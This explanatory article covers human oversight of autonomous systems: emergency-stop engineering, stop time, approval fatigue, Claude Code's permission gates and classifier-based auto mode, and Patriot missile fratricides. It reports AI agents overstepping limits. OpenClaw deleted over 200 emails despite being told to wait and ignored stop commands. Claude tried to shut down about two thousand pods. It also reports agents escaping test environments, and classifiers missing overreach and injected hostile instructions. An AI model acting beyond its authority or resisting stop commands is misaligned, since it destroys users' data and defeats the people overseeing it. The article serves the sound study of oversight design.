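# Human-in-the-loop oversight of autonomous systems and the problem of stopping many agents at once

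## How people oversee autonomous systems, and what an emergency stop requires

Human oversight of an autonomous system means that at least one person supervises a machine or program and has the authority to change or halt what it does. Engineers have built it into missile batteries, driverless taxis, factory robots and, more recently, AI agents. An agent, broadly, is any machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little or no step-by-step instruction. Some software agents start other agents, called sub-agents, and hand them parts of the task.

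Companies and governments usually deploy autonomous systems on the understanding that a person can step in. That person may need to catch one bad action by one machine, or to halt a thousand machines that are all misbehaving for the same reason. An arrangement that catches single errors well can be nearly useless for a mass halt, depending on whether the machine waits for the person, how long each step of a stop takes, and who can reach which machine.

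### In the loop and on the loop

In its strict sense, "human-in-the-loop" means that an action waits until a person approves it, though people also use the term loosely. "Human-on-the-loop" describes systems that act unless a supervising person intervenes. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, divided robotic weapons into three types by how much humans control them. An in-the-loop weapon delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but an operator can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon selects and attacks targets without any human input.

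Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes human-in-the-loop from human-on-the-loop oversight by the person's causal role. A person in the loop is "constitutive" because the process yields no output without their contribution. A person on the loop is "corrective" because the process runs without them, but they can prevent, modify or override its output. A quick way to tell the two apart is to ask what happens if the person stops responding. A system with a human in the loop waits, while one with a human on the loop carries on until someone gets a message to it to stop.

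*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes human-in-the-loop broadly, as any approach in which people take an active part in a system's operation, whether by giving feedback, checking output, making decisions or labelling data. The paper traces the phrase to several separate traditions. In aviation, the person in the loop must prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person must authorise an action, and in machine learning, the person's corrections become training data. A company that advertises "a human in the loop" could mean any of these, so a customer cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the system waits for a person's approval before acting.

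Neither strict label, in the loop or on the loop, guarantees that anyone is exercising judgement. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because it considered their supervision too limited to matter. People in the loop may also fail to exercise judgement, though the problem is subtler. A clerk whose stamp a process needs is part of that process and can stamp everything, whereas overseeing means being in a position to change the result. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts Baum and Laux's conclusion that oversight proper is a form of being on the loop.

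### Five designs

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation, from full manual control to full autonomy. Shneiderman reproduces the list in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the next, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At a higher level, it acts and then informs the human, and at the highest it ignores the human. Shneiderman calls the list "mind-limiting" because a single scale implies that more automation always means less human control, and he thinks designers can have a lot of both. When the concern is how to stop a system, five designs cover most of what organisations run.

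Requiring approval for each action is the most cautious form of oversight. The agent pauses at an approval gate until a person says yes. Israel's Iron Dome, according to Human Rights Watch, detects a rocket and sends a recommended response to an operator, who must decide at once whether to give the command to fire. The drawback of this design is the human attention it requires. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also reports that the amount of review a system will need is hard to predict. Two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 points needed human review at rates of 39.2% and 29.6% to reach the same reliability target. Reviewers who face many requests also tend to start approving them by habit, which is known as approval fatigue.

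Under supervision with a veto window, the system announces what it is about to do and does it unless someone objects in time. The standard example is the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, although sources differ on whether its operator approves or vetoes. Human Rights Watch quotes a US Army publication in which a human operator certifies the target, which sounds like approval. It also quotes the military writer P. W. Singer, who says the operator "really only exercises veto power" and has half a second to use it. With so little time, the difference between the two designs may be small.

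Remote assistance relies on the machine to request help. For instance, a driverless taxi whose lane is blocked by a fallen tree contacts a remote employee, who tells it which way to go around. The employee does not watch the taxi between calls.

In fleet supervision, one operator oversees many machines, as when a controller in a mine office supervises a dozen driverless trucks. Fan-out is the engineering term for the number of machines one person can manage without leaving them idle. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, in its consolidated text of May 2026, allows the remote supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery only to start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly. If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

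Finally, software can monitor a system and alert a person on call, with nobody watching until then. For example, software monitoring a payment service might wake an engineer at night when failed transactions exceed a preset level.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, doubt that any way of reacting to an agent's behaviour is enough by itself. Their example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She loses the benefit of delegating if she reviews each reply, but if she reviews weekly patterns instead, she learns that the agent has disclosed unpublished results only after it has done so. They propose that she do most of the oversight beforehand, by writing down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her, and then revise these after inspecting what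 happened. This supplements the five designs by settling in advance when one of them should be used, so that no time is spent on that decision in an emergency.

### The emergency stop in industrial engineering

Factories have long had emergency stops, and industrial engineers have worked out in detail what one must do. The reference text is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), or ISO 13850. A single human action must trigger the stop. The function must always be available and override every other operation of the machine, without impairing protections such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not itself restart the machine.

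ISO also requires designers to build the emergency stop so that nobody has to consider the resulting effects before deciding to press the button. Side effects are weighed during design instead. The emergency stop must complement other safeguards and may not replace them. The European Union's regulation has the same rule.

How the machine comes to rest is a separate choice. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a robot maker's manual, sets out plainly:

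- Category 0 removes the power immediately. The machine then comes to rest however friction and gravity dictate.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest in an orderly way, with the power on, and removes the power once it has stopped.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on.

Only categories 0 and 1 serve as emergency stops, according to the sensor maker Leuze; category 2 is an additional control function. In software, killing a program outright roughly corresponds to category 0. Letting it finish the record it is writing and then revoking its passwords is closer to category 1, and pausing it with its passwords still valid is closer to category 2.

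Emergency stop buttons also differ in how much they stop. ISO calls this the span of control, the "predetermined section of the machinery under control of specific emergency stop device(s)". On a long production line, one button might halt a single conveyor and another the whole hall. The designer sets this boundary in advance, and a worker cannot change it during an emergency. For machines designed to work together, the European Union requires that the stop controls also be able to halt all related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous.

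A stopped system should be in its safe state, the condition in which it does the least harm, and that state differs between machines. For a metal press it is close to standing still with the power off, though ISO notes that brakes and magnetic chucks (which grip a workpiece by magnetism) may need to keep running. A car needs its brakes and steering for as long as it is moving, so the European Union's regulation requires that a vehicle can still be steered to a stop if its assisted steering loses power. The car also needs somewhere safe to stop, since a stationary vehicle on a level crossing or in front of a fire station is a new hazard. An aircraft cannot stand still in flight, so its crew has to keep it stable and land it, which can take an hour. ISO exempts machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce. For example, switching off an airliner in flight would not make it safer.

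The same regulation requires remote-controlled machinery to halt automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time. Permission to run expires unless someone renews it, so the machine stops even if a broken radio link would keep a stop command from reaching it.

### Stop time

A stop takes four steps, and each takes time. Someone or something has to detect the trouble; someone has to decide to stop; the order has to reach the agent; and the agent has to get to its safe state. Stop time is the sum:

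stop time = detection time + decision time + delivery time + time to reach the safe state

Suppose a software agent begins taking two harmful actions a second. Its operators need 60 seconds to notice, 120 seconds to agree on a stop and 10 seconds to deliver the order, and the agent needs another 5 seconds to settle. It takes 390 harmful actions in those 195 seconds.

Of the 390 actions, 120 happen before anyone has noticed, 240 while people are deciding, 20 during delivery of the stop order, and 10 during settling. Delivering the order instantly would therefore prevent only 20 actions, while a rule that made the decision in one second would prevent 238. This is why circuit breakers, which halt activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit, are attractive.

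Each of the five designs shortens some parts of the sum and leaves others alone, or lengthens them.

| Design | What it shortens | Where time can still go |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | All four parts, for any action the reviewer refuses, because the action never starts | If the reviewer approves a bad action, nobody may be looking for the damage |
| Veto window | Detection and delivery: the system shows the action to someone already holding the control | The decision has to fit inside the window |
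| Remote assistance | Detection, when the agent recognises its own difficulty; the agent has often halted already | An agent that is confidently wrong never calls |
| Fleet supervision | Decision and delivery: one person has the controls for every machine | Detection, which gets slower as the fleet grows |
| Automated monitoring with a person on call | Detection | Decision: the person has to wake up, log in and work out what is happening |

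The time an agent needs to reach its safe state depends on how its makers built it. Oversight does little to shorten that time, except when a supervisor refuses an action before it starts. For example, a lorry at motorway speed needs the same braking distance however alert its supervisor is.

### Why people notice late and decide slowly

The example allowed a minute for detection, which assumes that somebody was paying attention. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic argument that this is a bad assumption. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied operators of chemical plants and similar processes. Once engineers have automated everything they can, the operator still has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

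Bainbridge concludes from vigilance experiments Mackworth published in 1950 that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She therefore calls monitoring for rare faults "humanly impossible" and says an alarm has to do it, but then asks who notices when the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes try to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

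The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

Taking over is no easier. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner when it is already behaving strangely. The operator also lacks an up-to-date understanding of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator summoned by an alarm does not get that time. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, similarly warns in its human factors design standard that users cannot stay aware of a system passively, and that reducing their involvement may lengthen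 their response in an emergency.

Bainbridge bases her advice on how fast things go wrong. She recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Where the process can safely be left alone for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

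Even a person who is paying attention to the evidence may still defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The definition by Mosier and colleagues covers errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows the system's advice when it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet* applies this definition to hiring software.

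An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how strongly a machine's suggestion can sway people. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the remaining forty, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the AI's suggestions, so the study measures trust in what people took to be a machine, and the percentages can't be assumed to hold in a hospital or a control room. But the effect appeared even though the readers had no half-second deadline, and expertise reduced it without removing it.

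Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents make all of this worse. An agent produces reasoning, plans and tool calls faster than its user can review them, and the user is often trying to get a job done while overseeing it. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their paper is a position paper, and some of its evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts of boredom. The older findings it builds on, about vigilance and automation bias, are much firmer. Those findings are enough to make one minute for detection and two for a decision look optimistic when the person overseeing the system has had nothing to do all week.

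### From one machine to many

The worker at the press knows which machine is causing the trouble, has a button wired to it, has an undisputed right to press that button, and sees the ram stop a moment later. These four things are all a stop needs, and local control like this provides them without anyone having to think about it.

A coordinated stop has to reach every relevant agent, across teams or organisations, within a known time. For this, people must deliberately arrange the same four things: a list of the agents, a channel to each one, stop authority (a recognised right to give the order), and a way to confirm that the agents have stopped. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in November 2026, lists nearly the same needs as questions: where the incident originates,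 who owns the mechanism that could halt it, how to contact them, and how anyone will verify that it worked.

Keeping the list complete is harder than it sounds because agents start sub-agents, teams forget test deployments, and an agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator's knowledge will not appear on any register.

The channel used to send the stop command determines how stop time grows with the number of agents. Suppose an operator has to stop a hundred agents like the one in the example, and detection and decision take the same time whichever channel is used. If a single broadcast reaches all the agents in 10 seconds, they take 39,000 harmful actions in total before they stop. If the operator has to reach them one after another, at 10 seconds each, the last agent stops almost twenty minutes after the trouble began, and the total rises to 138,000.

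Deciding who may order a stop gets harder as the stop affects more systems. Feldgoise and colleagues describe possible interventions at many levels, from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a data centre, or from blocking one network address to cutting the links between many. At each level, whoever has technical control of the switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. Broader interventions can also disrupt more unrelated activity. ISO's rule that nobody should have to weigh the effects before pressing an emergency stop is reasonable for one machine, but much harder to follow when the stop shuts down a data centre that many other people are using. Unless someone has settled beforehand who may order such a stop and on what evidence, people will have to argue about it during the emergency, which delays the decision.

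To confirm that every agent has stopped, an operator needs a complete list of them. Without one, an operator who receives 997 acknowledgements cannot tell whether there were 997 agents or 1,000. An acknowledgement also shows only that an agent received the order, so the operator needs to check from outside that it has stopped, by looking at the accounts, files or roads on which it was acting.

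## Approving a coding agent's actions one at a time

Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes software on a user's computer. It edits files, runs commands and fetches material from the internet. For most of its history it asked the user before nearly every action that could change something, so it is a detailed example of how approving each action, the most cautious of the five designs, works in practice. In August 2026 Anthropic began moving users to a default in which a second AI model answers most of these requests, and it published figures to justify the change. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the product, but the figures are detailed and some are unfavorable to it.

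### What happens at the gate

Suppose a coding agent proposes the command "npm test" to run a project's tests. Before running it, the surrounding program compares the command with rules that the user or the user's employer has written. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program first checks rules that forbid an action, then rules that require the user's approval, then rules that allow the action. It applies the first rule that matches, so a narrow permission cannot make an exception to a broad prohibition. The program normally runs read-only commands, such as listing a folder's contents, without approval, but it prompts the user before running a command it cannot fully interpret.

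If no rule determines whether an action is allowed, the agent pauses. The user sees a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and up to four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again about commands like this; yes, and let the second model handle later requests; and no. A no without a comment usually ends the agent's turn. If the user adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and looks for another way to proceed.

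Choosing "Don't ask again" creates a standing permission. For a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), the program saves the permission in a settings file and applies it to every later session in the same code repository, so one click can approve a command for months. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

The program enforces these rules, and the model cannot override them. A user can also write "never publish without asking me" in the model's instructions, but that only influences what the agent tries to do.

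### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's newer *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

An approval rate of 97% shows little by itself about whether users read the commands, because most commands are probably harmless and a careful reviewer might approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic contrasts this rate with the 39% of Claude's plans that users reject. But users reject plans for many reasons, including preferring another approach, so the contrast does not prove that they have stopped reading the commands.

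In a coding experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Once in each session, the text of a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

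The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose, so an engineer protecting her employer's customer database would probably do better. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. Still, even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step (human in the loop) to watching and stepping in (human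 on the loop).

That interpretation is plausible, but few of the interruptions look like emergencies. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The interruption rate does not measure how many harmful actions these users would catch in time.

### Why asking more often can be less safe

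If reviewers tire, every unnecessary question has a cost. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts that cost into a simple model. A simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability r, which depends on the number of requests already reviewed, ℓ, and on the reviewer's capacity, C:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The catch rate falls to half by the 50th request and is one in five from the 65th onwards. The formula does not account for rest or recovery.

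Turan hand-labelled 125 possible actions by a coding agent, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The set deliberately included many hard cases. Fixed rules and an AI model then gave each action a risk score, and every action at or above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because it scored below the threshold, so the reviewer never saw it, or because the reviewer was too tired to stop it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second. Turan looked for the threshold that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

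| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing every action was worse at every capacity. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from assuming a reviewer who tires, and that no real reviewers took part. Anthropic's experiment suggests that reviewers do tire, but that Turan's assumption greatly overstates how well they perform when fresh, since its fresh testers caught 17% of dangerous commands rather than all of them. Reviewers like these would stop few dangerous actions however often they were asked for approval.

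Even an alert reviewer has no agreed standard to apply. Turan had an AI model label the same actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The three agreed moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. These reviewers were simulated too, so the result is only a rough guide to how much real reviewers would disagree.

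### Twenty agents and one reviewer

Turan remarks that one reviewer cannot do this job for many agents. Some arithmetic shows how soon the limit arrives. Suppose 20 agents each make 30 requests an hour, and a person needs 15 seconds to review each request:

20 agents × 30 requests × 15 seconds = 9,000 seconds = 150 minutes

If 20 coding agents each make 30 approval requests an hour, and a person takes 15 seconds to review each request, then an hour of the agents' work requires two and a half hours of human attention. One person working without a break can cover eight agents. With 20, that person has 360 requests left over after the first hour, and can keep up only by spending six seconds on each.

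Fifteen seconds is long enough to recognise a test command, but not to find out whether somebody else is using the database that the agent wants to delete. An agent could plausibly make 30 requests an hour. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each message from a user set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred, although many actions need no permission.

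A major advantage of requiring approval is that when the queue gets too long, the agents wait, so an overloaded reviewer causes delay before causing harm. But waiting agents are of little use to the person running them, who can end the delay by granting standing permissions or turning off permission requests altogether. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

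### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

A tired reviewer may recover overnight, but Mitchell and colleagues worry about a slower loss of skill, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about plant operators' fading skills to people who hand their work to an agent.

They add that careless approvals may make the agent worse. Developers often treat user approval as a sign of success and may train later versions on it. If people approve whatever is easy to skim, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which give the next reviewer less information to judge by.

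The training loop is a conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility. Anthropic's usage data only partly fit the argument that skills fade. Users seem to approve individual commands out of habit, but experienced users interrupt more often than new ones, and users still reject many plans. These data describe what users do and cannot show whether they have become worse at judging code.

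Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine gives its user a page to evaluate, while an agent asks for authority to act in the middle of a plan. They agree that better explanations can help, but doubt that they will solve the problem, because a tired person has to read them with the same depleted attention, and a wrong explanation can increase trust in a wrong action.

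Their remedies include having users write down their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions for review, and enforcing breaks. They also suggest planting known errors to measure whether reviewers still catch them, much as Anthropic's experiment did, and separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. That separation would be a large change in everyday coding, where the person who approves the agent's actions is usually the one who wants the feature finished.

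### Asking about fewer things

Reviewing plans lets people focus on decisions they have opinions about. Anthropic estimated from around 400,000 Claude Code sessions that users typically make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. In the product's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and the program normally blocks edits until the user accepts it. However, accepting a plan also approves actions nobody has seen yet. An agent can carry out a sensible plan with a careless command, and the first option on the approval menu usually switches the agent to auto mode for the remaining actions.

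Sandboxing limits what an agent can reach, so most mistakes stay inside a closed environment and actions there need no approval. Anthropic describes it as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Sandboxing helps least when the agent has to work on the very thing that needs protecting, such as a user's email.

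A third approach is to require human approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' actions in a sample of nearly a million from its public interface appeared irreversible. If one in fifty of the requests from the 20 agents above needed a person, a reviewer would get 12 an hour and could spend two minutes on each, using 24 minutes of the hour. Anthropic argues that governments should not require human approval of every action, because this adds friction without necessarily adding safety. The company would benefit if governments took this advice, but its own experiment and Turan's model both support the point about attention.

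Someone still has to decide which actions are irreversible. Claude itself produced the 0.8% estimate, from limited context, and agents sometimes misjudge whether an action can be undone, for example by treating a shared resource as a private test copy. Small actions can also add up. If an agent deletes several thousand files, each may be easy to restore, but working out which ones it should have kept may take days.

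Auto mode automates the decision about which actions to stop. Reading files and editing those inside the project mostly go ahead without review. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and attempts to start sub-agents, go to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. In the original design, a quick check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever it flags.

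In Anthropic's first published tests, the complete system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. That 17% is about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not authorised it to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic conceded that for a user who carefully approves every action, auto mode was "arguably a regression".

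Later evidence is more favourable to auto mode. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that manual approval, as people actually practise it, is safer.

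OpenAI has adopted a similar design for Codex, its competing coding agent. Codex's Auto-review feature passes final approval to a separate reviewer agent, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products in 72 scenarios, run ten times each, where the agent came across hostile instructions. No attack succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode. Against Codex, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with permission checks turned off, so nearly all of Claude's advantage came from the underlying model, and the test is weak evidence of which company has the better reviewer. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

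Interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode by default on every plan, both in the terminal and in a widely used code editor. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Refusing an action and halting an agent

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that she had watched the AI agent OpenClaw rapidly deleting her inbox. Users can run OpenClaw on their own computers and connect it to accounts such as email. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director*, 2026). It had behaved well on a test inbox for weeks, but after she connected it to her larger, primary inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

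According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue's explanation was that the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the program condenses the earlier parts.

Yue was therefore relying on a request in a conversation, which worked only while it remained in the model's context, rather than on an approval gate like the one Claude Code's permission rules provide. Claude Code users can make the same mistake by relying on a message such as "wait until I review". Auto mode's classifier will block a deployment if the user has written this, but Anthropic's *Permission modes* warns that compaction can remove the message, and advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a rule that forbids the action.

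Once the deletions had started, refusing permission was no longer enough, and Yue had to halt the agent itself. Her repeated commands to stop had no effect. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in the post, which PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* reproduces. She ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and ended it there.

Detection and decision took little time, because she was watching the agent and knew at once that she wanted it to stop. Delivering the stop command failed, because from her phone she could only send the agent messages, which it did not obey. The control that worked was on the computer, outside the agent.

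An agent that has paused for approval can easily receive an instruction to stop, because it is already waiting for a response. Stopping a running agent requires a channel that works while the agent is busy. Older versions of Claude Code had no such channel for permission rules. Anthropic notes that a user who opened the permissions menu during a turn had to wait for the turn to finish. In current versions, a new rule takes effect from the agent's next action.

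An agent can also keep running after many refusals. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user, but in an unattended run there may be nobody to ask. Auto mode originally ended the run at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action does not run and Claude keeps working. This is reasonable if the classifier is blocking harmless actions by mistake, but it also lets an agent pursuing a harmful goal keep trying actions that the classifier may fail to recognise as harmful.

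### Other people's agents

Yue at least owned the agent and could get to the computer. An approval gate gives users control only over their own agents. The request appears in the session that started the agent, and the answer goes back there. Suppose two colleagues each ask an agent to tidy up a shared database, and both agents propose deleting the same old table. One user refuses, but the other approves, and the table is deleted. The colleague who refused never saw the other request and could not have answered it.

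A single approval can have large effects. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods (small units of running software on a shared computer cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. Anthropic reports that auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If the program had asked the agent's user instead, and the user had approved out of habit, any colleagues with jobs on those chips would have had no say.

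An employer's administrator can forbid particular actions across the company's installations of Claude Code, or turn off auto mode for everyone there. Sessions already in auto mode leave it once the new setting arrives. Each agent then goes back to asking its own user for permission, which slows the agents but does not halt them. The setting does not affect another company's agents, even if they are working on the same database.

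## Patriot missile crews in Iraq, 2003: seconds to overrule the machine

A coding agent can pause for approval without doing harm, but an incoming missile keeps coming while an air defence crew thinks. The Patriot is an American system that has defended troops and bases against aircraft and missiles since 1984. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft ten days apart, killing three airmen. Between the two losses, commanders told the batteries to hold their launchers back, so the case involves restraining many machines as well as overruling one.

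### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew sits. When the radar picks up an object, the computer follows its course (a "track") and classifies it, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The classification is based on the object's flight profile and on whether it answers an electronic challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft should send back a coded reply, but if its IFF equipment is broken, it sends no reply, just as an enemy aircraft would not.

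*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the operator's role depends on the system's mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, so the human is on the loop. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, so a veto remains possible for a short time after launch.

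Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more crowded air, where misidentifying a track is more likely. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement. The Army at first told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic. Afterwards the Army came to rely on it, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper but persuaded nobody, and the Army went on to cut its crews' training and experience.

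### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2.48 a.m. local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The track did not answer the IFF challenge, and they fired. Their missile instantly killed the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) contains the British inquiry's findings.

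There was little the crew could check in that minute.

| Source of information | What it gave the crew |
|---|---|
| The computer's classification | "Anti-radiation missile". The criteria covered missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them |
| Encrypted IFF | No reply. The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's had a fault, most likely a power failure |
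| Unencrypted IFF, which all coalition aircraft used | Nothing, because the battery had not loaded the codes |
| The wider picture at battalion headquarters | Only what came by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |

The airmen could not have helped either. They had procedures for flying with a broken IFF, but some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit.

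The inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command, which ran the war, investigated separately and decided that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

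It is unclear whether the crew wrongly approved the launch or failed to veto it. In the British account, the crew decided to fire and launched the missile, which sounds like approval, but Hawley blames the automatic mode for both losses. As with the C-RAM gun, the distinction probably mattered little to a crew with one minute, no useful information and instructions to trust the machine.

### Launchers on standby

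Hawley writes that after the Tornado was shot down, the fire units put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode and could still select targets, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second check before any missile was fired. This was a limited coordinated stop, and the chain of command supplied most of what it needed: known units, a way to reach them and undisputed authority to give the order.

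On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made the system register a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and died instantly.

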